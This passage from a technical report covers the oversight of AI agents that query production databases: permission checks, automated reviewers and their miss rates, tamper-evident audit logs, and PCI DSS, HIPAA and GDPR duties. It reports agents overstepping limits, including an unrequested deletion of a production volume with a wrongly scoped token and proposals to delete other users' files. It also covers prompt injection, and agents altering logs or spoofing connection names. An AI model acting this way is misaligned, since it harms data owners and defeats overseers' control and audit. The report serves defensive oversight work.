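3. If she only needs to explore the data, the agent can seek a partial preview, which exposes a small part of the table. It gathers her recent tasks, code changes and incident reports to infer why she needs the data. If a broken data pipeline got her out of bed at midnight, she is probably trying to repair it.
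4. A second agent, which works for the table's owner, examines the query. It considers whether the query asks for totals or a random sample, how sensitive the columns are, and what the owner's written procedures allow. Its model then produces a decision with reasons.
5. Ordinary code checks that decision against fixed risk rules, in case the agent has malfunctioned or someone has attacked it.
6. A daily budget, based on how much data employees typically use, limits how much she can see.

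If the analyst needs more access, her agent drafts a permission request and negotiates with the data owner's agent. A person still oversees this step, though Meta expects the agents to become more independent. The company logs every decision, lets data owners review them, and tests the system daily against past requests.

The design reserves human attention for requests that go beyond a small look at the data. But Meta's post gives no error rates, and testing against past requests can give the agents credit for repeating earlier mistakes, such as granting too much access. The budget would stop an employee from copying a whole table but not from looking up a former partner, which takes very little data.

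Meta built the process for employees and lists agents acting on their behalf as a problem it still has to solve. The budget and the query checks should work well for agents too, because they depend on what a request would reveal. Inferring a purpose from recent activity is riskier with an agent, because an injected instruction may have caused that activity.

### Intercom's list of approved commands

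Intercom reduces permission prompts by analyzing the commands its engineers have already approved. After five prompts in one Claude Code session, a tool suggests running the analysis. It collects every shell command the engineer approved from 14 days of session transcripts and sorts them into green (safe), yellow (caution) and red (never allow automatically). It then adds the green commands to the engineer's settings, so that Claude Code can run them without asking.

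Past approvals show which commands interrupt people most, but they are weak evidence that a command is safe. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Intercom's red category helps because a command can stay blocked no matter how often someone has approved it.

The sorting has to be strict about commands that can do almost anything. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A list like Intercom's is safest when it contains only narrow commands, such as one that shows a service's status.

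### What automated reviewers miss

Another option is to have a second model review each action. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could influence the review, and the results of its commands because they may contain injected instructions. A fast check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower one reconsiders the blocked actions.

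In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused only 6. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired human reviewer adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In tests on routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old files, and it proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else.

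The two results are compatible because Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, whereas these 143 out-of-scope actions looked ordinary, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying whose files the agent could delete and in which environment, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the rules were stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

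A human approver who didn't know the rule would probably have missed these actions too. Before a company adds reviewers of either kind, it should write down what each task covers and, where it can, build those limits into the agent's database access.

Even with clear rules, an automated reviewer can misjudge whether a user has consented. An earlier version of Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers also misled OpenAI's reviewer. That reviewer never receives the actions an agent takes inside its sandbox, so if a company lets the agent reach a live database from there, the agent can change records without any review.

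These systems still greatly reduce the load on people. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer handled 720 of 10,000 actions and refused 7, and only 3 had to wait for a person. At that rate, the 40 agents would interrupt someone less than once an hour.

### When approval is worth the delay

The low catch rates are an argument against asking people to approve every action, but not against asking them to approve rare, irreversible ones. A company gains from approval when the expected loss it prevents, *p* × *c* × *L*, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time, *K*. Here *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *c* is the share of harmful actions the approver catches, and *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.

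If one in 1,000 production deletions is a mistake and each mistake costs $500,000, an approver who catches mistakes at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, would save the company an average of $68 per deletion. Five minutes of the approver's time at $100 an hour costs about $8. If a narrow read goes wrong once in 100,000 times and each mistake costs $10,000, even a perfect approver would save only 10 cents per read, while 20 seconds of their time costs 56 cents. These error rates and costs are invented, but even large errors in them wouldn't change which of the two actions is worth reviewing. The calculation leaves out the time the agent spends waiting, which matters little for a deletion that isn't urgent.

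At PocketOS, an approval prompt naming the production volume might well have stopped the agent, because nobody had asked for a deletion. An enforced delay like Railway's can protect against deletions even without an approver, but a company can't take back many other harmful actions, such as sending an email to 50,000 customers or a payment to the wrong account.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. Stopping too early is annoying on harmless tasks, but it is the right habit for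 someone protecting a customer database.

The companies that sell automated reviewers accept part of this argument. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers, but it still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production themselves.

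## What must the audit trail show?

Suppose the company cancels the seven duplicate subscriptions, and a week later another customer complains that hers has stopped too. The audit trail must show whether an agent cancelled it and, if so, which agent it was, whom it was acting for and which ticket it was working on. It must also show the command the agent ran, which rows changed and who approved it. The trail must also record which customers' data the agent read, because the company may have to tell them after a leak.

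### What a database log leaves out

A reviewer can answer few of these questions from an ordinary database log if the agent used an engineer's login. pgAudit is an extension that adds an audit log to PostgreSQL. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* gives a sample entry in which a user called "alice" runs `SELECT * FROM revenue` on a finance database. The entry would not show whether an agent had used her login.

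| Question | What the database log shows |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | Nothing |
| Acting for whom? | The engineer's name, though she may have typed the command herself |
| On which task? | Nothing |
| Which statement? | The statement, sometimes without the values it searched for |
| Which rows? | A count at most |
| Who approved it? | Nothing |

Programs often send a query's values separately, as parameters. pgAudit can log these parameters but leaves them out by default, according to its *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging*. The log may then contain `WHERE email = $1` without the email address, so an investigator can't tell whose record the agent looked up. Row counts are also off by default.

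The log should record the customer number for each row a sensitive query returns, because a row count alone doesn't identify the customers. Suppose an agent listed the failed invoices last Tuesday and the log records only that the query returned 312 rows. Running the query again today would return a different set of customers, because some have paid since.

The agent's software can keep a second log. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the one for Claude Code, which can record each tool call, its result and whether a person or a setting allowed it. When a developer starts the session, the log attributes every call to her account. An investigator may not be able to tell who approved a command if the decision is marked "config", because the log doesn't show whether it came from company policy, the developer's own rule or permission she gave earlier in the session.

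### One complete record

A record of the seven cancellations could look like this:

```json
{
  "time":        "2026-12-04T10:12:09Z",
  "agent":       "billing-agent-4",
  "session":     "s-7c1e",
  "tool_call":   "call-0192",
  "acting_for":  "engineer@example.com",
  "task":        "BILL-2208",
  "model":       "example-model-2026-11",
  "credential":  "token-5531",
  "statement":   "UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id IN (881, 1204, 1377, 2056, 2390, 3118, 4402) AND status = 'active'",
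  "row_count":   7,
  "row_ids":     [881, 1204, 1377, 2056, 2390, 3118, 4402],
  "policy":      {"version": "billing-12", "decision": "approval required"},
  "approver":    "colleague@example.com",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-04T10:09:41Z"
}
```

If the customer who complained has subscription 5127, the investigator can see that this command didn't touch it, and she can search the log for the one that did.

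The credential field holds a token's reference number, never the token itself. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, includes a similar field in its sample record so an investigator can find every call that used a particular token. At PocketOS, such a field would have shown that the agent deleted the volume with a token meant for web domains. The sample also records the version of the policy that allowed the call, which matters if someone has changed the rules since.

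An approver's name in the audit trail doesn't prove that the person understood what they approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that even a digital signature can prove only that someone's key approved an action, not that the person understood its effect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design that usefully also stores the prompt the approver saw.

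Separate fields make the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in artificial logs and looked for the safety check on the agent's destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. They caution that part of the improvement comes from the search tool they used.

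### Joining the two logs

No single system knows everything in this record. The agent's software knows the session, the ticket and the model, while the database knows which statement ran and how many rows it changed. A shared identifier connects them:

1. The agent's software gives the tool call an identifier, here `call-0192`, and logs it.
2. It sends the identifier to the tool server along with the request.
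3. The tool server sets the identifier as the "application name" of its database connection. PostgreSQL can print this name at the start of every log line.
4. A separate logging system collects both logs and combines the entries that share an identifier.

With row counts and table names turned on, the database's half would look roughly like this, wrapped here to fit the page:

```
2026-12-04 10:12:09 UTC billing_agent_4 billing [48213] call-0192:
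LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,WRITE,UPDATE,TABLE,public.subscriptions,
"UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE ...",<not logged>,7
```

Claude Code can handle the second step by attaching a standard tracing identifier to requests it sends to MCP servers over the web. Tracing is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it.

Matching the logs by time instead would be unreliable. If 40 agents each send a query every four seconds, the database receives ten queries a second, and many of them will look alike.

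An agent that writes its own SQL could change the application name and make its queries look like another agent's. The tool server should therefore block the command that changes the name, and pgAudit can also log attempts to use it.

Matching the database log against the agent's tool calls also exposes gaps. If the log contains a statement from the agent's account with no matching tool call, somebody may have used the agent's credential outside the agent's software.

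### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions?

Companies that sell identity software sponsored the 2026 surveys that asked directly whether organisations can attribute agents' actions. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that in another, which the Alliance ran for Aembit, more than two-thirds of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A likely reason is that agents used shared service accounts at 43% of organisations and a person's identity at 31%, with some organisations doing both. Those figures come from Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which apparently covers the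 same survey.

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) gives the closest figure from a source without such a product. ISACA is a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields. Of the poll's more than 3,400 respondents, 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. The question covered all AI systems, not only agents, and measured confidence rather than success. No independent survey in this report shows how many organisations have traced a query from the database back to an agent and a person.

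### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did. It might do so because of an injected instruction or because someone asked it to free up disk space.

Only a database administrator with full rights can change pgAudit's settings, but pgAudit can't reliably audit those administrators, according to its documentation. This is another reason never to give an agent an administrator's account. A settings file in a code repository can turn off part of Claude Code's log unless the company has locked that setting, and a coding agent can often edit files in the repository.

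The software should therefore send each event straight to a separate system, where the agent's credentials can't edit or delete anything. The company can also make changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. Each record's hash covers the record and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*record*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

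If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the one that record 501 used. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain revealed the changes at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because no later record used that event's hash. Sealing the events in batches of 100 made those changes detectable too.

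An intruder could still rewrite record 500 and recompute every later hash, producing a false history with no internal contradictions. The company can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash it stored elsewhere beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when two companies disagree about what an agent did and have no third party they both trust.

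Neither method makes the log complete. If an agent reaches the database without going through the recorder, its access leaves no entry to protect. An intruder who controls the recorder can also write false entries from then on. Booth and colleagues still list tamper-proof logging of agents' actions and intent among their questions for the industry.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

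Crane quotes the PocketOS agent's explanation at length and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing". The explanation contains several kinds of claim, and a log could confirm only some of them:

| Claim in the explanation | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked the agent to delete anything | The user's prompts |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The list of tool calls |
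| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing in an ordinary log |

The last claim is about motive. Because the deletion had already come up in the conversation, a careless guess was an obvious answer to Crane's question. That answer may be true, but the model could probably have written an equally fluent explanation if something else had caused the deletion.

Researchers disagree about how useful a model's explanations of its own behaviour are. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a Microsoft Research paper, argues that they don't reflect the process that produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Help Predict Model Behavior* (2026) finds that they help predict what a model will do in similar cases, but rates 5–15% of them as egregiously misleading. An investigator can therefore use an explanation as a lead, but shouldn't base a conclusion on it alone.

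An experiment gives better evidence. When Anthropic studies why models behave as they do, it tests even compelling written explanations by changing the prompt and measuring what happens. A company could similarly replay the task on a test system, say 50 times with the original error message and 50 times with a clearer one. If the agent tries to delete the volume only in the first set, the message probably contributed. This requires the exact model version and inputs, which is a good reason to log them.

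Published advice differs on whether the audit trail should include the model's reasoning during the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning written before a deletion is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, since the outcome can't have influenced it. It may still be incomplete, so a company that keeps it should store it separately from the record of actions.

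### Personal data in the log

A full log contains much of the data it is supposed to protect, so an intruder who steals the log gets that data. A query may include a customer's email address, and its result may include her whole payment history.

Suppliers therefore tend to leave such details out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used standard for such logging, makes the text of an agent's search query optional and warns that it may be sensitive. Anthropic's Claude Code redacts prompts and tool inputs unless an administrator includes them. Even then, it truncates any input value longer than 512 characters, so the database's log may be the only complete record of a long SQL statement.

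Intercom deals with the conflict by keeping separate records. Its telemetry records 14 types of event in Claude Code sessions, such as the start of a session or a request for permission, but never captures prompts, messages or tool input. That is enough to study how people use the agent, but not to investigate a leak. The session transcripts contain the conversations, with hashes in place of usernames. Unless the company mixes a secret into the hash calculation, anyone with a staff list can identify users by hashing every name and looking for a match. The production console's audit trail is in a separate database.

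If a company keeps telemetry separate from the audit trail, it can give analysts the telemetry and let only investigators see the audit trail. The company can also store less in the audit trail. Customer numbers are usually enough to identify the people affected by a leak, so the log doesn't need their names or the contents of their records. pgAudit can limit logging to chosen tables or columns, for example to queries that read email addresses, but someone has to add each new table to the list or queries on it won't be logged.

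Sometimes an investigator needs the full contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and keep only hashes and basic details in the main log. An auditor looking into three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. The company can also make old contents unreadable by destroying the keys, without breaking the hash chain. However, the keys for each batch come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. How long the company must keep these records depends partly on the law.

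### When can review afterwards replace approval?

Many organisations already rely on reviewing AI actions after they happen. In ISACA's poll, 26% of respondents said that people review selected actions later, and 11% said people step in only after an alert. Another 36% said that people approve most actions before they happen, and 20% didn't know.

A log can't restore deleted data or recall leaked data. A perfect audit trail at PocketOS would have saved Crane some investigation, but the rental firms would still have had no booking records on Saturday morning. Deletions, payments and messages to customers therefore need a check or an enforced delay before they take effect.

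Reviewing access afterwards suits tightly limited reads, such as an agent reading one customer's failed invoices, as long as the results go only to people allowed to see them. Later review may also suit a small change, such as a label on a support ticket, if the log keeps the old value and nothing else acts on the new one. Cancelling a subscription doesn't qualify, because it triggers an email to the customer.

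Wove's agent is a harder case because it can look up any customer. Wove calls investigation "trivial" because it logs every request. The log would show that the agent opened another customer's shipment, but not whether the ticket gave it a reason to. If the log also included the ticket number, a program could check every lookup against the customer in the ticket, as Barrett and colleagues suggest for support staff.

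The longer an agent's work goes unchecked, the more can go wrong. Suppose it may read up to 500 rows per task and does 20 tasks a day. It could read 70,000 rows before a weekly review, but only 500 before an automatic check after each task.

Reviewers who read only a sample of sessions can easily miss improper lookups. If 1% of sessions include one, a reviewer who reads 50 random sessions has only about a 40% chance of seeing any. She would need to read about 300 to raise that to 95%. A program should check every session and pass the suspicious ones to a person who has time to investigate them. Uber allegedly failed to give anyone that time, and its alerts about staff misuse went unanswered.

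## Do laws and security standards treat agents differently from people?

Most laws on customer data hold a company responsible for how it uses the data, whether a person or a program reads it. Some security standards, however, have separate rules for people's accounts and service accounts. An agent that runs queries for an engineer may fall under either set of rules, depending on whose credentials it uses.

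### Payment card data

Card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), currently version 4.0.1 (2024). According to the council's *Just Published*, this version added and deleted no requirements, but several of its rules on accounts became mandatory only on 31 March 2025.

The standard distinguishes user accounts, which belong to people such as employees and contractors, from service accounts:

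| | User accounts | Service accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | The least the person's job needs | The least the program needs |
| Review of those rights | At least every six months | At an interval the company sets in its own risk analysis |
| Multi-factor login (a password plus, say, a phone) | Usually required | Not required for automated functions |
| Direct queries of stored card data | Only by the responsible administrators | No specific rule |
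| A person signing in to the account | Normal | Only in exceptional cases, with management's approval |

An agent that borrows an engineer's login is using a user account, so every rule in the first column applies. The council defines a service account as one that executes processes or performs tasks and that individuals don't typically use. An agent's own account fits that definition, so it could go longer between reviews than the engineer's. But the council warns that service accounts "pose more inherent security risk than user accounts", since they often have access that people don't.

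The table is hardest to apply to an agent that writes its own SQL. The limit on direct queries covers "user access", so a company could argue that it doesn't bind an agent with a service account. But the rule's stated objective is broader and prohibits "direct unfiltered (ad hoc) query access" by anyone except an authorised administrator. The rule protects very little if an engineer who can't query the card table herself can have an agent run any query she describes. On the safer reading, the agent needs a narrow view or a restricted request format like Wove's. The council's FAQ also lists accounts that can query card databases directly as typically administrative, so an agent with that access may come under the stricter rules for administrators.

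It's also unclear whether an engineer who directs an agent is using its account interactively. The standard defines interactive login as a person signing in to a service account "in the same manner as a normal user account". An engineer who types instructions to an agent never signs in to its account, so the definition doesn't cover her. But the council restricts interactive login because nobody can trace what the person did. The same problem arises if ten engineers instruct one agent and the log names only the agent. Delegation avoids this problem because each request also carries the engineer's name.

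The standard makes no such distinction for changes. A company has to separate roles so that it deploys only reviewed and approved changes, whoever wrote them. It also can't use live card numbers in staging unless staging has the same protection as production, which limits what an agent can find there.

*AI Principles*, advice published by the PCI Security Standards Council, says that AI systems have to meet the same standards as everything else that handles card data. They should have their own limited credentials, and a named person should be responsible for what they do. Because an AI system can't accept responsibility, it shouldn't give management-level approval, but it may carry out actions that a person has approved. Depending on the risk, that approval can range from blanket permission to a separate decision for each system.

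These principles are guidance, but the standard itself supports the limit on approvals. It requires "authorized personnel" to approve each account's rights, and its glossary defines personnel as employees, contractors and consultants. If a company let agents grant access to card data, as Meta does for small previews of its own data, a person would probably have to approve the access.

Practitioners still find gaps in the standard. jPOS, a payments software project, objects that the standard doesn't address agents running in a company's own systems. The council guidance that jPOS discusses covers a much narrower question, how assessors may use AI. The *AI Principles* answer part of the objection but don't specify which column of the table an agent belongs in. In *AI and PCI DSS*, jcmunera is also unsure how often to review an AI system's account and whether multi-factor login applies to it,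 and expects both questions to come up in assessments.

### US health records

The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, cover most hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers. The Privacy Rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the data they use to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose". The rule has exceptions, such as disclosures to a doctor for treatment, but repairing software isn't one of them.

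To apply this limit, a hospital has to identify which people in its workforce need which data. An agent isn't a person, so it isn't part of the workforce, but the limit still applies when it reads a patient's record for an engineer, because the hospital is using that record. If an appointment reminder failed to send, the agent may need the patient's phone number and appointment time, but it has no more reason than the engineer to read the diagnosis.

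The Security Rule, which covers electronic records, requires controls that give access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights. An agent therefore needs a grant of access just as an engineer does. The hospital must also record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health records, regardless of who or what caused it.

The requirement for unique user identification is harder to apply to agents. The hospital has to assign "a unique name and/or number" to identify and track users, and the rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". This definition leaves open whether an agent is an entity. If an agent is one, it needs its own identifier. Otherwise the user is presumably the engineer, and the hospital has to be able to trace the query to her. A delegation token that names both the agent and the engineer meets the requirement under either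 reading. A service account shared by several agents and engineers may not, because the hospital may be unable to tell which of them made the query.

The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, so a hospital should check for amendments before relying on this wording.

### Personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers operations on personal data "whether or not by automated means", so it covers a query to that data whether an engineer or an agent sends it. The company that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, is responsible in either case.

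Purpose limitation means that a company may collect data only for specified purposes and can't then use it in ways incompatible with them. A customer who gives a shop her address for a delivery can expect someone to look it up if the parcel goes missing. But neither an engineer nor an agent who comes across the address while fixing the delivery system should add it to a marketing list. An agent may be more likely to combine data from several systems, because it can search them all in a minute.

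Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This favours the counting queries and narrow views described earlier. It can also lead to different access for the same task. If an agent can find a fault from error codes alone but an engineer would have to read the customers' messages, access to the messages may be necessary for the engineer but not for the agent.

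The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk. Controls designed for engineers may therefore not be enough for agents, which are more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a customer's note. Companies must ensure that "any natural person" with access to personal data uses it only on the company's instructions. That wording doesn't cover agents, but a company whose agent followed a hidden instruction could still have breached its general duty of security.

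New technology can also trigger an impact assessment, which a company must complete before starting any type of processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. An agent with broad access to health records could easily require one, even if engineers have read the same records for years.

A model's supplier is usually a processor, meaning an organisation that handles data on the company's behalf. The agent itself isn't a processor, because it is software, not a person or an organisation. The company needs a contract with the supplier, which may use the data only on the company's documented instructions. The company doesn't need such a contract when an engineer reads the data herself.

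A separate article restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a customer credit could be such a decision, but looking up an invoice isn't. An agent that refuses credit may therefore need human involvement for reasons unrelated to its database access.

### Financial reports

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes managers of companies listed in the US responsible for "an adequate internal control structure" for financial reporting. The act doesn't distinguish people from programs. Separation of duties comes from the control frameworks companies adopt and the tests auditors run, not from the act itself. Under a typical rule, an engineer who changes billing code can't also be the only person who approves and releases the change.

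Separation of duties is meant to make it hard for one person to commit a fraud and hide it. GitHub's rule against counting an engineer's approval of a change she asked Copilot to write fits this purpose. An agent that reviews her change isn't an independent check either if she can edit its instructions. A reviewing agent that another team controls is a harder case, and a company would need to persuade its auditor that the check is independent.

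These controls matter much more when an agent changes data than when it only reads it. If an agent cancels subscriptions, it changes the revenue the company will record, so the company needs evidence that someone authorised the cancellations. Reading failed invoices can't make the company's accounts wrong, though the agent can still leak customers' data.

### NIST's planned rules for agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use and many companies adopt voluntarily. The current edition, revision 5, applies least privilege to "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)". It also requires organisations to identify each user uniquely and link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". An agent working on an engineer's ticket fits this description closely, and a delegation token records its link to the engineer. An agent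 that runs every night fits less well, because it may not be acting for any particular user.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust its controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for uses that include single agents and groups of agents. Digital Health Insights gives coding assistants as an example of a single agent, so the single-agent overlay should be directly relevant to agents that query production databases.

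Neither overlay for agents exists yet. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places them in the last of five planned volumes, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. NIST had planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in October the project's page still offered only an outline for predictive AI, so the schedule has probably slipped. One question for the overlays is who can hold separated duties, because the catalogue's control on separation of duties refers to the duties of "individuals".

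### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
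- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law covers

From those dates, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee them effectively while they are in use. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, and access to sensitive data alone isn't enough. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk, while one that investigates why an invoice failed is unlikely to be. The classification is less clear for an agent that debugs the applicant-ranking software, but it probably isn't high-risk if it only reads error logs and plays no part in judging applicants.

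The EU AI Act contains one explicit two-person rule. When some systems identify a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EU evidently considers two human approvals justified for this kind of AI output, but it didn't extend the rule to database access.

### Government guidance on agents

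In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Their advice is stricter about agents than any of the binding rules above. The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

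Taken literally, this would keep agents away from card numbers and patients' records, however good the review. Yet much of the document covers how to control agents in riskier work. The agencies recommend giving agents separate identities, limited rights and just-in-time credentials for privileged actions. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, in advance. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend checking authorisation afresh for every request, because an attacker can exploit permission checked only at startup.

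They warn that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents", which is a reason to treat agents differently. But they also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. A company can act on both points by adding a check for agents to its usual access system.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The approving agents should run different models, because copies of one model make the same mistakes.

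Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It similarly advises companies to limit agents' access to tools and data and to set checkpoints where a person has to approve the agent's next action.

### One query at an online pharmacy

Suppose an online pharmacy in the US bills health insurers and takes card payments. A customer's payment fails, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent runs this query:

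```sql
SELECT payment_status, error_code, card_last_four
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 60218;
```

The `orders` table also holds full card numbers and the names of medicines. If the pharmacy sells to people in the EU, the GDPR covers their orders as well. These duties apply whether the engineer or the agent runs the query:

- Someone with authority has to approve the account's right to read card data, and the right can't be broader than the work requires (PCI DSS).
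- The query has to stay within the minimum necessary, so it should leave out the medicine (HIPAA and, in similar terms, the GDPR).
- The pharmacy may use the data to fix the payment but not for an incompatible purpose (GDPR).
- The system has to record activity (PCI DSS and HIPAA), and the pharmacy has to review the logs of systems that store card data every day (PCI DSS).
- The pharmacy has to protect the data with suitable security (all three).

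`SELECT *` would return the same order with its card number and medicine, which would be hard to justify for either of them. Even with the narrower query, the pharmacy has given the agent more access than the task requires if the agent's account can read the whole table.

Using an agent adds a legal duty if the data it retrieves goes to an outside model supplier. HIPAA generally requires a pharmacy to have a contract with a company that handles patient data on its behalf (a "business associate"), and the GDPR requires one with a company that processes personal data on another's behalf (a "processor"). A human engineer could read the same data without a new contract.

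The remaining duties depend on the account:

| Question | Agent uses the engineer's login | Agent has its own service account |
|---|---|---|
| How often must the pharmacy review the account's rights? | Every six months | As its risk analysis determines |
| Does multi-factor login apply? | Yes, when the engineer signs in | No, for automated functions |
| Can the agent query the card table directly? | Only if she is a responsible administrator | Unsettled |
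| Whose identity does HIPAA require the pharmacy to track? | The engineer's | Unsettled: the agent's, the engineer's or both |

Multi-factor login gives less assurance than it seems to when an agent works in an engineer's session. It proves that the engineer was present when she signed in, but the agent may run hundreds of queries after she has left her desk.

When an engineer delegates work to an agent, user access and service-account access are combined, and PCI DSS has no separate category for that. A cautious pharmacy would apply the user rules to what the engineer can learn through the agent, and the service-account rules to the agent's own key.

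Reviewing agents' accounts every six months, as with people's accounts, would take little time. A company with 300 agents would do 600 reviews a year, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. But an identity that lasts for one 30-minute session will expire long before its first review. For agents with such short-lived identities, the company should instead review the policy that determines which rights each new session gets.

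The pharmacy also has to decide how long to keep its record of the query. PCI DSS requires at least 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months available immediately. But the GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep identifiable personal data for longer than it needs. Keeping customers' names out of the log makes it easier to comply with both.

### Can the approval step differ?

None of these texts requires companies to use the same approval step for agents and engineers. PCI DSS already treats people and programs differently, for example by exempting automated service accounts from multi-factor login. HIPAA and the GDPR let companies choose most of their own controls, and neither requires a manager's approval before each database session. GitLab's requirement that each request for production data be approved is therefore stricter than the general rules in these texts, for both engineers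 and agents.

A company can safely make the review step stricter for agents. The GDPR requires security to match the risk, which is a good reason for stricter review when an agent reads text written by outsiders. The joint guidance recommends prior approval for any high-impact action.

A company can also make review lighter for agents, as long as it still meets the minimum that applies to everyone. It could skip a manager's approval for an agent that can read only one order's status and error code. But it couldn't give an agent access to the whole table of card data without someone's approval, or release an agent's change to the payment system without review.

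The unsettled points mostly concern agents that act for a person but use their own accounts. Until the PCI Security Standards Council or NIST clarifies them, a company that handles card data should ask its assessor in advance how it will classify the agent's account, and record the reasons. An engineer's limits should still apply to the data she can get through the agent. Otherwise, the company could remove a restriction on its staff by giving the agent a service account.
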